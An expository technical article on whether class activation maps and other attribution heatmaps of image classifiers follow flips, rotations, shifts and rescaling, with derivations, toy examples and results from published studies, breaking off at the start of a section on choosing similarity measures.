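# Consistency of image classifiers' attention maps under rotation, scaling and flipping, and its worth as evidence of faithful explanation

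## Attention maps and what it means for them to follow a transform

An attention map is a heatmap drawn over an image to mark the regions that led a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images, to a particular label. For a photograph of a pedestrian and the label "jeans", a good map would highlight only the legs. People use these maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the object or on something that often appears next to it. *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations* (Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2021) notes that a network can learn to recognise "fish" by the hand if someone is usually holding the fish in the training pictures. Class activation mapping, one of the most widely used ways of computing attention maps, has grown into a family of methods. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that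 propose or analyse some version of it, excluding the many that only use one.

When a photograph of a pedestrian in jeans is mirrored, a competent classifier gives the copy the same label. The heatmap should be mirrored too, but often it is not. Guo, Zheng and colleagues showed examples for the labels "jeans" and "face mask" in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2019). They used ResNet50, a standard convolutional classifier with 50 layers, and had included flipped images in its training. The map for a label still highlighted different parts of the person in the original and the mirror image, and some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with jeans or face masks. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues start from the same observation about flipped and rotated images, and the networks they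 try to repair include much newer designs.

Pillai and Pirsiavash point out that a map may look wrong because the method that produced it is flawed or because the network is really deciding for the wrong reasons. The way the map and the label are computed from the same numbers explains how the map can fail to follow a transform while the label stays the same.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds strongly wherever its learned pattern appears, which may be an edge in the early layers and something closer to a part of an object in the last ones. One filter's responses, arranged on a grid by position, form a feature map, or channel. The grid shrinks from layer to layer. ResNet50 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells each.

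The network then discards position through global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with its mean, so that 49 numbers become one. To score a label, a final layer multiplies each mean by a weight specific to that label, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In a classifier that can assign several labels to one picture, such as the one Guo and colleagues trained, a sigmoid function then converts each score to a value between 0 and 1, and the label counts as present if that value exceeds 0.5.

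Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that one can apply the same weights before the pooling instead of after it. Let F_k(m,n) be the value of feature map k at cell (m,n), and W(j,k) the weight that connects channel k to label j. Class activation mapping, or CAM, computes

M_j(m,n) = Σ_k W(j,k) · F_k(m,n)

at every cell. The result M_j is a grid the size of one feature map, and it is specific to label j, because another label has other weights. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph, with smooth interpolation between cells, gives the familiar heatmap. The smoothness flatters it, since only 49 numbers lie underneath. The enlargement also takes for granted that a cell reports on the pixels directly below it, although a unit in a late layer draws on a much wider stretch of the image.

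CAM has a property that most heatmaps lack: its average is the label's score, apart from the bias. With H rows and W columns in the grid, the score s_j is

s_j = Σ_k W(j,k) · (1/HW) Σ_m,n F_k(m,n) + b_j

and since the order of the two sums makes no difference, this equals

s_j = (1/HW) Σ_m,n M_j(m,n) + b_j.

(Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, so in their version the score is the map's total. They also set the bias to zero, having found that it hardly affects classification.)

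For example, suppose a network has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid and no bias. Written row by row with a slash between the rows, the first channel is (2, 0 / 0, 1) and the second is (0, 0 / 0, 1). Their weights for "jeans" are 2 and −2. The map is then (4, 0 / 0, 0), because the first channel contributes 4 in the top left corner and the two channels cancel in the bottom right. The map's average is 1. Pooling the channels first gives means of 0.75 and 0.25, and their weighted sum is also 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

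### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network in which average pooling comes directly before the output layer. ResNets have that layout. Older networks such as VGG-16 have further layers in between, and to use CAM on them Zhou and colleagues had to cut those layers out and retrain. That costs accuracy: on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the altered VGG-16 gets 33.4 per cent of its first guesses wrong, against 30.4 per cent for the original, according to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Their own method leaves the network as it is and obtains the channel weights from gradients:

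1. Run the image through the network and take the score s_j for the chosen label, before any function turns it into a probability.
2. Pick a convolutional layer, normally the last, and compute the gradient of s_j with respect to every cell of every feature map there. The gradient tells how fast the score would change if that one cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of feature map k. This average, α_k, is the weight of the channel.
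4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set every negative value to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

On a network that CAM can be applied to, CAM and Grad-CAM give nearly the same map. The gradient of s_j with respect to every cell of channel k is W(j,k) divided by the number of cells, so Grad-CAM produces the CAM map divided by that number, with negative values set to zero. In the toy network the weights become 0.5 and −0.5 and the map becomes (1, 0 / 0, 0), which looks the same as the CAM map when each is scaled to its own maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call Grad-CAM a strict generalisation of CAM.

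Removing negative values does matter, though, because a negative cell in a CAM map is evidence against the label, and the average equals the score only if such cells are included. Once Grad-CAM clips them, the average no longer has a fixed relation to the score. On networks with other layouts, it has none even before clipping. Selvaraju and colleagues clip because the maps otherwise also highlight other objects. Without clipping, a box drawn around the map failed to locate the object in 75.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 59.7 per cent with it. Averaging the gradients in step 3 is also a choice. Pillai and Pirsiavash instead multiply gradient and activation cell by cell, arguing that averaging discards information about location.

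The word "attention" has two meanings here. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, attention weights are numbers the network uses while it runs to determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. An attention map in the sense of CAM or Grad-CAM is something an outside observer computes about a network, and it can be computed for every label even in ResNet50, which has no attention layers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) stress in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that raw attention weights are not specific to a class, so a picture of a cat beside a dog has a single set of them, whereas Grad-CAM gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Grad-CAM also works on vision transformers if one treats the patches as the cells of a grid. "Attribution map" is the wider term for any map that scores regions or pixels by their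 importance for a prediction, however the scores are computed.

### Invariance and equivariance

A transform is label-preserving if it does not change the correct label of the image. Flips, rotations, shifts and moderate rescalings usually qualify, but shrinking a photograph too far makes its contents unrecognizable. Under a label-preserving transform, the predicted label should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same, and the attention map should be equivariant, meaning that it undergoes the same transform as the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates both properties with a cat that moves one pixel to the right. The probability that the picture contains a cat should not change, and an outline of the cat should move with it.

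Write I for the image, T for the transform and g for the whole procedure that turns an image into its attention map for a given label. Equivariance of the map is then the condition

T(g(I)) = g(T(I)).

The condition compares the flipped map of the original photograph with a new map computed from the flipped photograph. Guo and colleagues state it as an equality. Jiao and colleagues write "approximately equal" and note that the "invariance" people ask of attributions is more precisely equivariance. A literally invariant map would stay on the left of the picture after the flip moved the person to the right. Attention consistency means that attention maps are approximately equivariant under label-preserving transforms.

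The formula relies on two conventions. First, T acts on the image on one side and on the map on the other, so a flip reverses 224 columns of pixels in the photograph but 7 columns of cells in the map. Second, g must refer to the same label throughout. If the classifier's top prediction changed from "jeans" to "skirt" after the flip, comparing their maps would conflate a change of label with a change of location. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) avoids this in its brain-scan study by taking the top prediction on the untransformed image and using that class for both maps.

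In the general theory, equivariance is a looser notion. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call a representation equivariant if some fixed rule, the same for all images, predicts how it changes when the image changes. Invariance is the special case in which the representation stays the same. The rule need not resemble the change to the image. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the example of a simple edge filter whose output, when the image is rotated by 180 degrees, rotates with it and also changes sign. The output follows a fixed rule, but a test that checks only for rotation would register a large error. This is a serious complication for a network's hidden layers, since nobody knows in advance which rule to expect. For an attention map the rule is known,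 because the map is supposed to mark places in the image and its marks must move as those places do.

### One score, two maps

The toy map is (4, 0 / 0, 0). If we flip the image from left to right, an equivariant map becomes (0, 4 / 0, 0), but the network might instead produce (4, 0 / 0, 0) again.

| | Map, row by row | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 1 |
| Flipped image, expected | 0, 4 / 0, 0 | 1 |
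| Flipped image, obtained | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 1 |

The score is 1 both times, and the sigmoid turns it into 0.73, so the prediction is invariant. But the map differs from the expected one by 4 in each of two cells and agrees in the other two, so the mean squared difference is (16 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8. Inspecting the predictions would not reveal this error.

The arithmetic of the toy case carries over to larger maps. A 7 by 7 map has 49 values, and the score fixes only their average. Data augmentation, the common practice of adding flipped or rotated copies to the training set under their old labels, trains the network to score the copies correctly. In a network with the CAM layout, that means getting the average right. Augmentation may well improve the maps too. Schlesinger and colleagues found that it usually makes a network's internal representations more consistent under transforms, but they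 stress that it does not guarantee this.

Crabbé and van der Schaar show a real example using another attribution method, Gradient SHAP, on a small picture of a T-shirt. Their classifier gives the picture and its transformed copy exactly the same probability of being a T-shirt, but the two maps clearly do not match.

Whether a map follows a transform is a separate question from whether it is a good explanation. The literature judges explanations by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people think the relevant region is. Faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the model's prediction depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two, because an explanation that convinces its reader but misdescribes the model may be worse than any other kind. Poolpol and colleagues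 describe how the two can differ in medical imaging. A heatmap can highlight a tumour even though changing that region barely affects the prediction, and a faithful heatmap can look useless to a doctor because the model relies on something other than the disease. Attention consistency does not imply plausibility or faithfulness. For example, a network that recognised fish in every orientation by the hand holding them could have maps that followed each flip exactly and marked the hand every time.

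## When an attention map must follow the transform

A CAM map is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, so it follows a transform whenever all of those feature maps do. An ordinary convolutional network comes closest to guaranteeing this for shifts. It offers no guarantee for flips, rotations and rescalings, though training may make its feature maps follow them approximately.

### Shifts

At each position x, a convolutional layer multiplies the patch of the image there by a filter, value by value, and adds up the products. For one channel f and one filter ψ, the response is

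r(x) = Σ_y f(y) · ψ(y − x).

A convolution's response at x is Σ_y f(y) · ψ(y − x), where f is the image and ψ is the filter. Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Substituting y + t for y then gives Σ_y f(y) · ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the old response at x − t, so the response has also shifted by t. Cohen and Welling (2016) give this derivation in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* and note that it holds except for edge effects. The ReLU, which follows most convolutions and sets negative values to zero, preserves the shift because it is applied identically at every position.

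Networks lose the property when they shrink the grid by keeping only every second position (a stride of 2). *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, which takes the larger of two neighbouring values. The row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). If the row first moves by one step, with the value that drops off one end re-entering at the other, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the pattern is lost. A two-step shift would preserve the pattern, because it moves the shortened row by exactly one place.

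Every further halving doubles the size of the harmless shift. ResNet50 halves its grid five times on the way from 224 pixels to 7 cells, so a shift of 32 pixels corresponds to exactly one cell of the map. Other shifts, unless they are multiples of 32 in both directions, have no such guarantee. That leaves one safe shift in 1,024. For another network, InceptionResNetV2, it is one in 3,600, according to Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

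Padding can make the one-cell rule inexact even for the safe shifts. A filter at the border needs values from beyond it, and networks usually supply zeros. A shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame and leaves a gap on the other side. Zhang avoided both effects in experiments on small images by making the filters and shifts wrap around at the edges. With ordinary padding, the rule is exact only for cells that the border does not influence. The last layer of a deep network may have few or no such cells, because each unit there depends on a wide area of the image.

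Azulay and Weiss measured how one-pixel changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs affected the predictions of several pretrained networks. When they moved a cropping window by one pixel, ResNet50's top label changed for 6 per cent of pictures in one software package's version of the network and 14 per cent in another's. When they shrank the photograph, pasted it onto a black background and moved it by one pixel, the figures were 20 and 29 per cent. These results bear on attention maps because, in a network with the CAM layout, a class's score depends on the average of its map. A map that only moved within the frame would keep the same average and therefore the same score, so a changed score means that the map changed in some other way.

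The reverse does not hold, as one of their examples shows. Blurring a single spike in a row of seven, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0). Starting with the spike one place to the left gives (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so global pooling gives the same score, although only the last cell keeps its value. The changed values are harmless because the blurred row is smooth enough to reconstruct the values between the cells, and a heatmap enlarged with the right interpolation would move with the spike. Azulay and Weiss call such a response shiftable. But if the next layer lets through only values above 5, the two rows become (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0), and both the score and the map now depend on where the spike fell.

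The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling, and Zhang built this into several common networks. Blurring raised the rate at which ResNet50 gives two shifted copies of an image the same label by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur, and also raised accuracy slightly. It kept the internal feature maps of a VGG network closer to true shifts of one another, which is the property CAM needs. But blurring is only a partial remedy, as the threshold example suggests. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift could still change a blurred network's label about 15 per cent of the time when the pasted photograph was small.

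Later designs come much closer. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) treats the nonlinear layers as well as the subsampling, and obtains invariance to shifts by whole pixels and by fractions of one. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports a similar repair for a small vision transformer. The ordinary version keeps its label under 83.7 per cent of random whole-pixel shifts and the altered one under 99.2 per cent, with practically the same accuracy. Shift sensitivity is thus a property of common designs rather than of image classifiers in general. (Removing the stride altogether also works. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on small images and found it perfectly shift-invariant, but the computation becomes very expensive for large ones.)

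Training on shifted copies did not solve the problem. The networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had all been trained on randomly cropped pictures, so a photograph and its one-pixel shift were equally likely to appear. They argue that a network learns to ignore shifts only for pictures that resemble its training set. ImageNet photographers put the subject in the middle and at a certain size; nearly all the Tibetan terrier pictures, for example, are close-ups of a face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the test pictures most like the training pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 per cent of the time.

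### Flips and rotations

The derivation above fails for rotations at the filtering step. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as turning the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original image, and then rotating the response. The feature map therefore follows the rotation if the filter looks the same when turned, but few useful filters do. The same is true for flips.

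For example, suppose an edge-detecting filter subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour, so that it responds to a step from dark to light. On the row (0, 0, 1, 1), its responses are (0, 1, 0). On the mirrored row (1, 1, 0, 0), they are (0, −1, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0, 0). An equivariant feature map would again be (0, 1, 0).

A network can compensate by learning a second filter that detects steps from light to dark. That filter does not respond to the original row and responds with (0, 1, 0) to the mirrored one. The pair of feature maps follows the flip if the two maps are also swapped, although neither map does so alone. Whether the attention map follows the flip depends on the label weights. If both channels have a weight of 2 for "jeans", the CAM map is (0, 2, 0) for both rows. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the map is (0, 2, 0) for the original row and (0, 0.5, 0) for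 the mirrored one.

The architecture doesn't force a network to learn such pairs in every layer, with equal weights at the end, though training may push it that way. Cohen and Welling cite Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, learned representations that change predictably under flips, rotations and rescalings, though it wasn't designed to. But as the edge detectors show, a predictable change in the whole stack of feature maps is not enough to make the attention map follow the transform.

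Striding can also introduce asymmetry. If a layer keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 of a row of eight, then after a flip it keeps the values that were at 8, 6, 4 and 2, so even symmetric filters sample the mirrored image at different points. Rotations other than quarter turns place pixels between grid positions, so software has to interpolate them, and the corners of the image leave the frame. Some of the disagreement between the two maps then comes from resampling rather than from the classifier.

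### Rescaling

Rescaling changes how many cells of the map an object covers. Suppose we take a photograph in which an object fills 4 by 4 cells, shrink it to half its width and height, and paste it onto a blank background of the original size. The object now fills 2 by 2 cells. A filter tuned to wheels of the original size may no longer respond to the smaller ones, and four cells can show little of the object's shape.

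For CAM, exact invariance of the label's score is also incompatible with exact equivariance of the map when the object is shrunk within the image, unless the score apart from the bias is zero. If the map shrank with the object to a quarter of its area and kept its values, with zeros around it, its average would fall to a quarter, and the score would fall with it. To keep the score, the map has to become four times as strong where the object is. Comparing maps only after scaling each to its own maximum avoids the problem. So does enlarging the input instead, because the map then grows too and its average can stay the same. ResNet50, for example, produces a map of 14 by 14 cells from a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels.

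### What exact invariance guarantees

So far we have reasoned from the classifier's layers to the map. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead ask what follows if the classifier as a whole is invariant. Its invariance implies a great deal about maps made of gradients with respect to the pixels.

Write the image as a long list of pixel values x and the transform as a matrix P that rearranges them. Flips and quarter turns have this form, as do shifts that wrap around. Let f(x) be the score, and suppose that f(Px) = f(x) for every image. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives, by the chain rule,

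Pᵀ ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x).

For a matrix that only rearranges entries, the transpose Pᵀ undoes P. Multiplying both sides by P therefore gives

∇f(Px) = P ∇f(x).

The gradient at the transformed image is the transformed gradient. For example, consider an image of two pixels with the score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, which does not change when the pixels are swapped. The gradient of this score is (x₂, x₁), which equals (5, 3) at the image (3, 5) and (3, 5) at the swapped image (5, 3). The derivation requires the transform to leave the score unchanged for all images in a neighbourhood, not just for one photograph, because a derivative depends on the score at nearby images.

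Many attribution methods do more than take a gradient. Integrated Gradients, for example, starts from a baseline image that represents the absence of information, averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph, and multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that such maps are still equivariant if P rearranges pixels and the transform leaves the baseline unchanged. Flips and rotations leave an all-black baseline unchanged, but not one made of random noise. The same condition applies to methods that replace one pixel at a time with its baseline value and record the drop in the score. The T-shirt maps did not match because Gradient SHAP draws its baselines at random, so the mismatch came from the explanation method and not the classifier.

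CAM and Grad-CAM use a layer deep inside the network, and it is less obvious that an invariant output constrains that layer. The toy network in the previous section kept its score when the image was transformed, but its map did not move. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that the inner layers are constrained if the network's parameters are identifiable. This means, roughly, that the only other parameter settings that compute the same function are trivial variations, such as the same channels in a different order. If such a network is exactly invariant for every possible input, each of its layers is equivariant in some form.

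In a convolutional network under rotation, this form means rotating the feature maps and possibly reordering and rescaling the channels. The final layer must then give matching weights to channels that trade places, as with the two edge detectors, so the CAM map must rotate with the image. A network of this kind could not behave like the toy one and remain invariant on all images. But ResNets use ReLUs, and whether networks with ReLUs are identifiable in the required sense is a well-known open problem. Trained classifiers are also only approximately invariant.

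### Why near-invariance is not enough

Approximate invariance of the score does not give approximate equivariance of the gradient. Let d(x) = f(Px) − f(x) be the small difference that remains between the two scores. Repeating the derivation with this term included gives

∇f(Px) = P ∇f(x) + P ∇d(x).

The error in the map is the gradient of d, the difference between the two scores, and this gradient can be large even if d is small everywhere. For example, if d(x) = 0.001 · sin(10,000 · x₁), the scores never differ by more than 0.001, but the slope of d reaches 10, and no test of the predictions would detect this.

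*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes one way vision transformers can produce such steepness. The network multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so the gradient has one part from the multiplication and another from the change in the weights. The second part can amplify a perturbation that barely affects the output, and *DAVE* leaves it out of its attribution maps.

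Crabbé and van der Schaar observed the effect while training WideResNets whose design strongly favours invariance under rotations and reflections but allows training to break it. They measured equivariance by the cosine similarity between the map of the transformed image and the transformed map of the original image, averaged over the transforms, with 1 for perfect agreement. As the networks trained on small colour photographs, their predictions remained almost invariant, but their gradients lost their equivariance.

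A second experiment gave a similar result with shifts. The researchers replaced a convolutional network's global pooling with a layer that assigns a separate weight to every position, which removes the built-in invariance, and then trained the network on randomly shifted pictures. It became almost invariant again, but its attribution maps were markedly less equivariant than before the replacement. In their fifth guideline, the researchers therefore advise users not to assume a linear relationship between a model's invariance and the equivariance of its explanations. An attribution method that passes the test on an exactly invariant model may fail it on a nearly invariant one.

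This fragility applies only partly to CAM. CAM uses no gradients, and the gradients that Grad-CAM takes at the last layer of ResNet50 are constants, so a steep d cannot disturb them. In both cases, the arrangement of values within the feature maps can still go wrong. On other architectures, Grad-CAM's gradients can also be disturbed, although averaging them over each channel should reduce the effect.

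### Building equivariance into the network

Cohen and Welling supply the rotated filters instead of relying on the network to learn them. Their group-equivariant network applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, or in eight versions with mirror images, and all versions share one set of learned values. With rotations alone, each filter yields four feature maps. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and reorders the four in a fixed way. Taking the maximum over the four at every position gives a single feature map that rotates with the image. A CAM map computed from such feature maps must also rotate with the image.

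On handwritten digits in random orientations, this network had an error rate of 2.28 per cent, compared with 5.03 per cent for an ordinary network with about as many parameters. Taking the maximum after every layer, rather than only at the end, gave 3.21 per cent, presumably because it discards information about the relative orientation of a digit's parts before later layers can use it. The design also helped with ordinary photographs, which are mostly upright. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, it reduced the error rate of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.45 to 6.46 per cent without augmentation, and from 5.61 to 4.94 per cent with it.

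The guarantee covers only the transforms the designer built in. Cohen and Welling's layers handle quarter turns and flips, but not a 10-degree rotation or rescaling. With striding, the guarantee holds only for shifts by multiples of the stride, and the designer must choose the sampled positions so that the grid maps onto itself when rotated.

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, object that equivariant layers may still leave the explanation inconsistent. Their network, SITE, computes its explanation as part of its prediction. It generates a prototype for each class from the image's features, then multiplies features and prototype entry by entry. The grid of products serves as the map, and their sum is the class score, much as in CAM. Wang and Wang obtain equivariance through a training penalty rather than through the architecture.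 They compute prototypes from a shifted or rotated image, transform them back, and penalise their distance from the features of untransformed images of the class.

SITE reached about 89 per cent accuracy on transformed CIFAR-10 images, comparable to an ordinary ResNet-18. Grad-CAM maps were slightly more consistent on SITE than on the ResNet, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 against 0.84. Maps from another attribution method, excitation backpropagation, were less consistent on SITE, at 0.12 against 0.25. Training a network to make one kind of map equivariant evidently does not make all its other maps equivariant.

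### Averaging over transforms

One can also leave the network alone and repair the map afterwards. Let G be a set of transforms that form a group, meaning that any two of them in succession, and the inverse of any one, are again in the set. The four quarter turns and their mirrored versions form a group of eight. Given any procedure e that turns an image into a map, compute the map of every transformed copy, turn each map back, and average:

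e′(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ e(gx).

To see that e′ is equivariant, apply it to an image that some h in G has already transformed, and write k for gh, so that g⁻¹ = h k⁻¹:

e′(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ e(ghx)
= h · (1/|G|) Σ_k k⁻¹ e(kx) = h e′(x).

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the corresponding result for explanations that should be invariant, such as a list of the concepts present in a picture, which can be averaged without undoing the transform. When the group of transforms is large, one can average over a sample of it. In their experiments, invariance rose steadily with sample size and became perfect once the sample included the whole group.

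Wróbel and colleagues average over small rotations and shifts to clean up the maps of vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches, which leaves a grid-like pattern in the map. The pattern stays in place when the image moves, so realigning the maps and averaging them blurs it away, while marks that move with the object reinforce each other. The equivariance is only approximate, because small rotations can add up to a large one and so do not form a group.

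Averaging maps over flips can hide which part of the image a network used, as the toy network shows. Its map was (4, 0 / 0, 0) for both the original image and the flipped one. Flipping the second map back gives (0, 4 / 0, 0), and the average of the two is (2, 2 / 0, 0). The flipped image gets the same averaged map, which is its own mirror image, so the equivariance is perfect. But the network used the top left corner both times, and the averaged map marks both top corners.

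The averaged map accurately describes a different classifier, one that scores all the transformed copies and takes the mean. For gradients this is exact, because the gradient of the mean score is the average of the turned-back gradients. Anyone who uses the averaged predictions can therefore use the averaged map with them. For the original classifier, Crabbé and van der Schaar advise enforcing invariance of an explanation only if the model itself is invariant. Jiao and colleagues similarly object that work that treats the predictor as fixed can make explanations less inconsistent while the model still relies on evidence that changes with the transform. The averaged map's consistency is also not evidence about the model, because the proof that averaging produces it assumes nothing about the classifier or the original map. The proof holds equally for an untrained network and for a procedure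 that assigns an arbitrary pattern to each image.

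## How far maps change in practice

Rotating, scaling or flipping an image usually changes an ordinary trained classifier's attribution maps much more than its predictions. The size of this difference depends on the attribution method and the way the maps are compared.

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, drew 500 photographs from ImageNet and worked with the 391 that their ResNet50 classified correctly. They applied six transforms. Changes of brightness, hue and saturation should leave the map as it is. Rotations of up to 18 degrees, rescalings of up to 11 per cent and shifts of up to 6 per cent of the image should carry the map along. They computed a score in four steps:

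1. Apply the transform at evenly spaced strengths, and record each time the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
2. Compute the map of every transformed copy and its Pearson correlation with the expected map. For colour changes the expected map is the original one. For the other transforms it is the original one rotated, rescaled or shifted in the same way.
3. Plot probability and correlation against the strength of the transform, move each curve so that it equals 1 at the untransformed image, and take its average height.
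4. Divide the average for the correlation by the average for the probability.

A score below 1 means that the map is less stable than the prediction. Tětková and Hansen chose the ranges so that the probability drops by about 10 per cent at one end, which keeps the divisor fairly close to 1. The scores are therefore roughly equal to average correlations.

| Method | Rotation | Scale | Shift | Brightness | Hue | Saturation |
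|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 |
| Input × gradients | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 |
| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 |
| Relevance propagation, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 |
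| Relevance propagation, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| Relevance propagation, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 |

Relevance propagation distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels, and its three variants use different rules for doing so. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU in the backward pass. Both methods can be quite stable, although Guided Backprop did badly on the same study's test of faithfulness. Plain gradients score only 0.127 under rotation, so the map of a rotated photograph hardly resembles the rotated map of the original, even though the network still recognises the object.

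Colour changes generally disturb the maps less than geometric ones do. The exception is the last variant in the table, whose maps change more under brightness changes than under any of the geometric transforms. VGG16 and a small EfficientNetV2 showed similar tendencies.

Tětková and Hansen also trained two versions of each network, one with a limited set of augmentations and one with a richer set. The two versions of ResNet50 had almost equally stable maps under changes in brightness. For the other five transforms, the evidence is box plots, from which they also conclude that augmentation does not reduce the problem. However, even the limited set included flips and randomly resized crops, so both versions had trained on shifted and rescaled images, and no version was trained without augmentation.

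Training with augmentation changes which parts of an image the maps highlight. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) compares the CAMs of networks trained with various augmentations to those of a baseline network on the same test images. The median correlation was below 0.5 for every augmentation. That is a large change, but it doesn't show whether the new maps follow transforms any better than the baseline's.

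### Grad-CAM and the COSE score

Tětková and Hansen did not test CAM or Grad-CAM. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on photographs of barley grains, added Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, but did not test Grad-CAM itself.

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) test whether Grad-CAM maps stay equivalent when a transform leaves the predicted class unchanged (consistency) and differ when the prediction changes (sensitivity). For flips, rotations and shifts, they reverse the transform on the second map before comparing it with the first. To get changed predictions, they use transforms that fool the network, as well as earlier versions of the network saved during training.

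Their measure of similarity is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers developed to compare pictures roughly as people see them. With μ for the mean of a map, σ² for its variance, σ₁₂ for the covariance of the two maps, and two small constants to keep the division stable, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)).

Consistency is the average SSIM over pairs with the same prediction, and sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over pairs with different predictions. The COSE score is their harmonic mean, 2cs/(c + s), which is low if either one is low. For example, a method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 scores 0.45.

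Daroya and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on five datasets and four architectures, each with two kinds of pretraining. ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt are convolutional. The other two are transformers. ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other, and Swin-T restricts attention to local windows. Training included flips, rotations and shifts. Grad-CAM came first in 65 per cent of the settings and had the highest overall score, 64.7 per cent, just ahead of BlurIG at 63.2. BlurIG is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. The table gives averages over the five datasets for four of the methods.

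| COSE score, per cent | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

Daroya and colleagues conclude that the methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks. The average scores support this conclusion, but ResNet50 accounts for much of the difference. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order gradients, the convolutional network ConvNeXt scores better than either transformer.

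Half of the COSE score measures sensitivity, which rewards change, and the other half measures consistency across flips, rotations, blur and contrast changes combined. Grad-CAM's score of 64.7 per cent is therefore not the share of cases in which its maps followed a transform. On consistency alone, Grad-CAM scored highest of the seven methods. With Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, convolutional networks had slightly more consistent maps than transformers, so the transformers' higher COSE scores for these two methods come from sensitivity.

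The same distinction helps explain Grad-CAM's worst result, 44.0 per cent for ResNet50 on CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's broad highlights caused it. If a map covers most of the bird, it looks much the same whichever species the network predicts.

### Choosing a measure

Studies of map stability use at least six measures, and these can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Suppose a flipped image should have the map (8, 6 / 0, 0). One network produces (4, 3 / 0, 0), which has the right pattern at half the strength, and another produces (6, 8 / 0, 0), which has the two upper cells swapped.

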